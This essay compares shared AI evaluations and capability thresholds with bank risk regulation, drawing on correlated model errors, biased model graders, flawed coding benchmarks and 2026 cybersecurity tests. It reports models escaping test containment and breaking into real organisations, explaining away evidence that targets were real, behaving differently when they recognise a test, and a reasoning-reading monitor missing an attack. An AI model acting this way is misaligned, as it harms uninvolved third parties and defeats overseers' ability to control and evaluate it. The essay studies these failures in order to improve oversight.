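B and C add safeguards when they use their own tests, but no company does when they all use the shared test. C can still protect itself by setting a stricter threshold of 10%, but it needs a reason to do so, and its result on the shared test was reassuring. Being free to set a stricter threshold therefore protects a company against a shared error only if it leaves a margin larger than the error.

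Separate tests also have weaknesses. If safeguards are expensive, B and C have a reason to switch to a test like A's. German banks' risk estimates similarly drifted down once lower estimates let them hold less capital. A floor is also hard to enforce if each company measures it in its own way. For these reasons, Anterola and colleagues want both halves, and dropping the shared procedure would not simply remove the danger.

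Using several measures is a possible compromise. Hernández de Cos says Basel III combines multiple metrics so that each offsets the weaknesses of the others. Anterola and colleagues likewise propose tracking how well AI models find and exploit real software flaws separately from whether they can complete a whole attack. Using several tests would help if each misses different things, but every company would still be running the same set.

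## Evidence on whether shared AI tests and thresholds would fail together

Researchers have studied shared error in AI far more than shared exposure or shared reaction. Most of their studies compare AI models rather than tests. The results are still relevant to tests because companies use AI models to grade and monitor other models, and a grader is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades.

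### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, using answers from two public leaderboards. One leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, so unrelated wrong guesses would match a third of the time. The models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

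The same study simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the models' agreement is error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that removes agreement due to luck:

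similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly will agree about 81% of the time, mostly because both are right. If they agree 90% of the time instead, their similarity, which measures agreement beyond that expected level, is 0.46. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this.

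Newer models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. Chen used the same kind of one-factor model as the Basel II mortgage formula to predict this rate from how often pairs of models failed together, and got 2.1%. Seventeen problems are a small sample, but the gap suggests that a regulator who compared models two at a time would underestimate how often they all fail.

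Combining many models' answers doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that averaging 15 small models' numerical estimates hardly reduced their bias. If the models' errors had been unrelated, averaging would have reduced it nearly fourfold.

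*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and cites 0.1–0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Agreement on a "wrong" answer can also mean that the answer key is wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer on seven questions, and the paper attributes this to flaws in the test. Bad answer keys are probably not the main explanation, though. In the study of numerical estimates, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious answers changed the shared error by only about 5%.

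### Models as graders

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions correctly, and an equally accurate model grades it without an answer key. If their mistakes are unrelated, the grader will be wrong on about four of the 20 questions the first model got wrong, and it will accept one or two of those wrong answers because it chose the same option. If their mistakes overlap, so that the grader is wrong on ten of the 20 and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it will accept six. A company that uses one model to watch another for dangerous actions has the same problem, because a monitor that shares the other model's mistakes will miss more attacks.

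Goel and colleagues found this kind of favouritism in all nine graders they tested, even after allowing for the accuracy of the graded models. One grader from the Qwen family judged a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones, because a grader marks a correct answer as wrong if its own answer differs. This is a problem for capability thresholds because a new model is often stronger than the models available to grade it, so they may underrate its ability.

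### SWE-bench Verified

Nearly every leading developer reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a problem description and must change the code to pass hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after three engineers had checked each task. The company tracks such abilities as part of its safety framework.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

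- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task didn't mention, such as a particular name for a function, and so rejected working solutions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task hadn't asked for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

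The second problem was that models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and each could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. All three companies had trained on public code, so switching to another company's model would not have avoided the problem.

Faulty tests understated what models could do, while memorised answers overstated it. Understating is worse for a safety threshold because it can hide a dangerous ability. Companies want high scores on coding tests, but they want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities because a high score can require expensive safeguards.

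In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. By July it had withdrawn that recommendation because an audit suggested that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken too, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tasks were checked so loosely that incomplete solutions passed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from project histories.

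This is a clear case of a shared test misleading many companies at once, though there is no evidence that it led anyone to release a dangerous model. OpenAI could also abandon each test without anyone's permission, which would have been harder if a treaty had named the test.

### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

In several tests during 2026, AI models that were supposed to attack simulated computer networks broke into real organisations' systems instead. Most of the known cases involved one private testing company, Irregular:

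| Developer | What its models did | Who ran the test | How the models got online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into outside systems in four incidents | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake |
| Meta | Broke into one organisation | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake |
| Google | Broke into three companies | Irregular | Faulty set-up of the test |
| OpenAI | Attacked a real website | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake |
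| Anthropic and OpenAI | Took unauthorised actions online | UK AI Security Institute | Testers allowed internet access |

Irregular told the BBC that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. OpenAI gave a matching account of its own case in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Google confirmed Irregular's role in its case, and Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, also blames a misconfiguration. The reports on Google establish a shared evaluator and a similar kind of fault, but not that its models got out through exactly the same gap.

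Accounts differ on how much else the incidents had in common. CTech reports that Irregular traced the problem to a single scenario, in which engineers gave a fictitious company a name that matched a real web address. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three different scenarios. The mistaken name explains only one of them, and the cause all three shared was the open connection.

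Other incidents had different causes. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UK institute had deliberately given models internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and OpenAI says the institute had not clearly told the models how they could use it.

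The open connection is a good example of shared error, because each developer relied on the same company to seal off the test. Anthropic's earliest case dates from January, but Anthropic started looking only in late July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. At first Anthropic could reach only two victims, and neither had noticed anything.

No common rule required the developers to use Irregular. A rule that required certified evaluators might concentrate testing further if few firms qualified, as certification did for insurers' catastrophe models.

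The open connection wasn't enough to cause a break-in either. In its first search, Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found attacks on real organisations in six. In July the company mainly blamed the test set-up. By September it had concluded that its models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. The incidents show a shared weakness in how the tests were contained, but they don't show that the tests wrongly measured what the models could do.

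Shared tests have another weakness, in that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it.

### What a threshold leaves unmeasured

A common AI threshold could give developers a reason to rely on whatever it doesn't count, much as low risk weights gave banks a reason to buy particular assets. The EU's threshold counts the computing operations used in training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models' abilities increasingly improve through techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power when it answers. The threshold doesn't count that computing power, so two models can be equally far below it even if one works on each problem a hundred times longer and solves much harder ones.

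So far this shows a gap in the measure, but it doesn't show that the threshold has changed what developers do. Developers have a strong commercial reason to use these techniques anyway, because they make models better. The evidence on bank conduits was more convincing, because banks clearly preferred the guarantees that let them hold less capital. Comparable evidence for AI might be a cluster of models trained with slightly less computing power than the threshold, especially if no such cluster existed before the law.

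A threshold based on abilities would close this gap but leave others. If it covered only attacks by a single model, for instance, developers would have less reason to test what many copies could do together. Whether developers would shift their work toward systems of many copies depends on how costly the safeguards are, just as banks' shifts depended on the cost of capital.

### Is there a counterpart to forced selling?

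One bank's forced sales lower asset prices for all the others, but AI has no obvious equivalent. When a company's model crosses a capability threshold, the company may have to delay the model or restrict who can use it, but this doesn't make its competitors' models more dangerous.

The cybersecurity incidents are the closest example of one company's trouble changing what another did. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. This response reduced the danger, and would have been harmful only if companies had kept releasing models while their tests were suspended.

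A common rule could create a milder problem by making many companies need the same evaluators at once. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the turnaround for its tests is usually 48–72 hours. If a sudden advance pushed several companies over a threshold in the same week, evaluators might rush or rely on one standard set-up. This is plausible, but nobody has documented a case. Companies could also wait, whereas a bank losing its funding often cannot.

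### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

An AI developer can run thousands of test tasks in a short time, while a bank has only about 250 trading days a year to check whether its VaR model is accurate. But the developer's results don't show whether the test predicts harm outside it. Anthropic's many pre-release checks gave no warning of behaviour as serious as that in the incidents. Banks had the same problem before 2007, when years of good daily results were little guide to a crisis.

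AI also has far fewer firms than banking. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated AI safety frameworks in 2025, so there would be few tests to compare even if each company used its own.

In the earlier example of ten firms, diversity helped only if joint failures did disproportionate damage. That condition holds for AI if, say, hospitals and power companies could switch to another developer's model when theirs fails. It doesn't hold if a single public model could help someone start an epidemic, because the safety of the other models wouldn't prevent that. For that kind of danger, one good shared test is better than separate tests of the same quality at each company.

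Banking and AI also differ in who bears the harm from a failure. A bank's shareholders bear its first losses, but the organisations that AI models broke into had no part in the tests. In a letter questioning Meta's safeguards after the company's disclosure, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) identified the victim only as an undisclosed third party. Harm to outsiders is a good reason to set a legal minimum, as it is in banking, but it doesn't settle whether every company should measure risk the same way.

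A fixed common test is more dangerous in AI than in banking because AI changes faster. The EU took 19 years to replace its trading-book rules for banks. At the pace of 2026, AI developers would outgrow dozens of tests like SWE-Bench Pro in that time. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work, but that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

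### A common floor with several tests

Current AI tests are far from uniform. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) found no agreed standards for evaluating general-purpose AI. Results can change with the wording of a question, the tools a model may use or how hard testers try to bring out its abilities. Even with the same wording, one test gave noisy results across ten runs. A company can therefore get a reassuring result by testing weakly, without cheating.

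This is a strong argument for common standards on matters such as how many runs to make and what to disclose, but a weaker one for a single common test. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could be harmful in such a young field, and propose a standing group of independent researchers to keep standards up to date. The Basel Committee was slow to revise its rules even though it was a standing body, so such a group would also need the power to withdraw a bad test quickly.

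A middle course is to agree on a common floor but check each model against it with several independent tests. Suppose each test misses a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time, and a company must add safeguards if any test flags its model. The correlation below works as in the Basel II formula:

| Tests of each model | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of flagging a safe model |
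|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 10% |
| Three tests with unrelated errors | 0.8% | 27% |
| Three tests with errors correlated at 0.5 | 5% | 22% |
| Three tests with identical errors | 20% | 10% |

Even when they share much of their error, three tests miss far fewer dangerous models than one. They also raise more false alarms, each of which could delay a useful model or burden it with unnecessary safeguards.

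Recent audits suggest that a second check can find problems the first one missed. Anthropic's first search for incidents skipped some records, and it discovered its fourth incident while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the incidents. One that read the models' reasoning missed the most serious case because it classified the attack as a simulation based on that reasoning. A different safeguard that screens for cyberattacks would have blocked the attack.

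However, it is easy to overestimate how independent tests are. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks and a separate review by engineers found 249. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so neither could find a fault that the filter had missed. To be independent, several tests of a common floor would need different designers, tasks and graders. They would also need to run on separately built systems, because three well-designed tests on Irregular's network could all have had the same open connection.
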